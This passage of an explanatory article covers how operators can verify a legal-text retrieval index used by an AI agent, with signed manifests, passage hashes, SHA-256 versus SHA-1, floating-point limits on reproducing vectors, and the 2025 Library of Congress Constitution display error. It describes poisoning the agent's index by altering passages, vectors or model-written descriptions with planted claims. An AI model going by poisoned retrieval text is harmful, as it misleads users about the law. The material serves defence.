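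Suppose a regulation allows 30 days for an appeal, and an intruder changes it to 10 in the operator's index. The official text still has a valid signature, but the second party's passages contain 30, so the hashes differ. If the manifest also lists a hash for each passage, the second party can find the altered one immediately.

The operator should sign the manifest on a different machine from the one that holds the index, or the intruder could write a new manifest to match the false passages. A copy in someone else's transparency log would also prevent the operator from quietly replacing the manifest later.

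A successful rebuild shows only that the index was correct when the second party compared it. To catch later changes, the agent's software can compute the hash of each passage it retrieves and check that the hash appears in the signed manifest before passing the text to the model. This check is fast enough to run for every answer.

Converting XML to plain text and splitting it into passages should give the same result each time if the software versions, settings and file order are the same. The operator should remove anything that varies between runs, such as timestamps, so that the hashes match. The Living Library describes an open-source archive of laws whose contributors follow a similar rule. They correct the software that produces the archive and never edit the output by hand, so anyone can run the software again and get the same archive.

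Ideally, the second party should write its own conversion software. If both parties use the same compromised program, they will produce the same false passages, just as everyone who built from the altered XZ release got the same backdoor.

The manifest should also list a SHA-256 hash of each file. Git uses an older method, SHA-1, by default, and researchers have shown that two different files can be made to have the same SHA-1 hash. An insider could create such a pair, have colleagues sign the harmless version, and then substitute the other. GitHub checks for known attacks of this kind, but the SHA-256 hashes would protect the operator without relying on GitHub.

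TAF's developers are also testing in-toto, a system that records each step in producing the signed law from the original files. If this works, an operator's manifest could extend a record that begins with the government's drafting software.

### Why vectors may not match exactly

The vectors that an agent uses for searching are harder to reproduce. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In the standard 64-bit format:

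- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

An encoder adds up millions of numbers, and graphics processors divide this work in ways that can depend on the chip, the software and how many passages they process together. Two honest parties can therefore encode the same passage and get vectors that differ in the last few digits, which gives them completely different hashes. They may get exact matches if they use the same hardware and fix the order of calculation in the settings. If an outside company provides the encoder, they may not be able to control the hardware or settings.

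| Step | Should a rebuild match exactly? | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Download of a fixed version | Yes | Content hashes |
| Conversion to text and splitting | Yes, with ordinary software and fixed settings | Passage hashes |
| Descriptions written by a language model | Often not | The meaning, against the source passages |
| Vectors | Not always | The numbers, allowing for small differences |
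| Search structure | Depends on the software | Results for a set of test questions |

Patil found that changing an amount in a passage barely moves the passage's vector, so comparing vectors cannot replace comparing the text. The auditor should first confirm that the passages match exactly, then compute new vectors from them.

An intruder who alters only the vectors can hide a true passage from the agent's searches, but can't make the agent read a false one. Test questions can reveal that a passage is hidden if they cover it. Rounding may swap two passages with nearly equal scores, so a small difference in order is not evidence of an attack.

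Descriptions written by a language model are the weakest point, because the model may word them differently on each run. They can also carry planted claims, as in the building regulations test. An operator can use the descriptions to find passages but give the answering model only the passages, whose hashes the agent can check.

### Errors with valid signatures

A publisher's mistake gets the same signature as correct text. While preparing to adopt TAF, several governments found missing paragraphs and numbering mistakes dating as far back as the 1970s. If they had signed these laws without reviewing them, every later check would have confirmed the faulty text as authentic. Route Fifty's *D.C. code meets open government on GitHub* (2018) reports that a reader named Tauberer found an error in data attached to a published Washington, D.C., law and proposed a correction through GitHub.

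Correcting such a mistake in TAF creates a new signed version. The old version stays in the history because it was the published law at the time.

The Library of Congress made a more prominent error in August 2025. Its Constitution Annotated website, which explains the US Constitution, lost the end of Article I, Section 8, and all of Sections 9 and 10. Section 9 protects habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court. The library blamed a "coding error", according to Axios' *Library of Congress blames "coding error" for missing sections of online Constitution* (2025).

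The official review supports that explanation. In *Review of the August 2025 Constitution Annotated (CONAN) Website Display Error*, Benoit (2026), the library's inspector general, reports that a staff member left out a required tag near the clause on armies during a routine update on August 4. The website's software stopped processing Article I at that point, so the rest of the article disappeared. Benoit found no evidence of wrongdoing or outside influence.

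Members of the public reported the missing text on August 5, and staff uploaded a corrected file. The next day, somebody accidentally overwrote it with the faulty version at 10:57 a.m. and again at 12:06 p.m. Staff closed the case by 4:45 p.m. They should have been able to catch the original error on a test server, but the server crashed often and did not always match the public site. The library has since updated its automatic check for missing tags.

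TAF would probably not have prevented this. If staff had signed the incomplete page, every signature and hash would have been valid. Rollback protection would not have stopped them from restoring the faulty file, because TAF would have recorded it as a new version with a higher number. But TAF would have let readers see exactly when the text disappeared and returned. Although the library already kept the files in Git, people outside the library had to rely on archived copies of the website.

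A manifest would not have exposed the error either, because a second party processing the same incomplete page would have produced the same incomplete passages. But it would have let an auditor identify which answers the agent gave while the sections were missing from its index.

The agent could have found the error by checking another source. 404 Media's *Constitution Sections on Due Process and Foreign Gifts Just Vanished* reports that the National Archives website still showed the full Constitution. An operator can also have software hold any update that removes a large part of a document. The rule can be stricter for the Constitution, where any missing passage is an error because amendments are added without deleting the original text. Ordinary laws can lose sections through repeal, so the agent should look for the repealing act before it accepts the shorter version.
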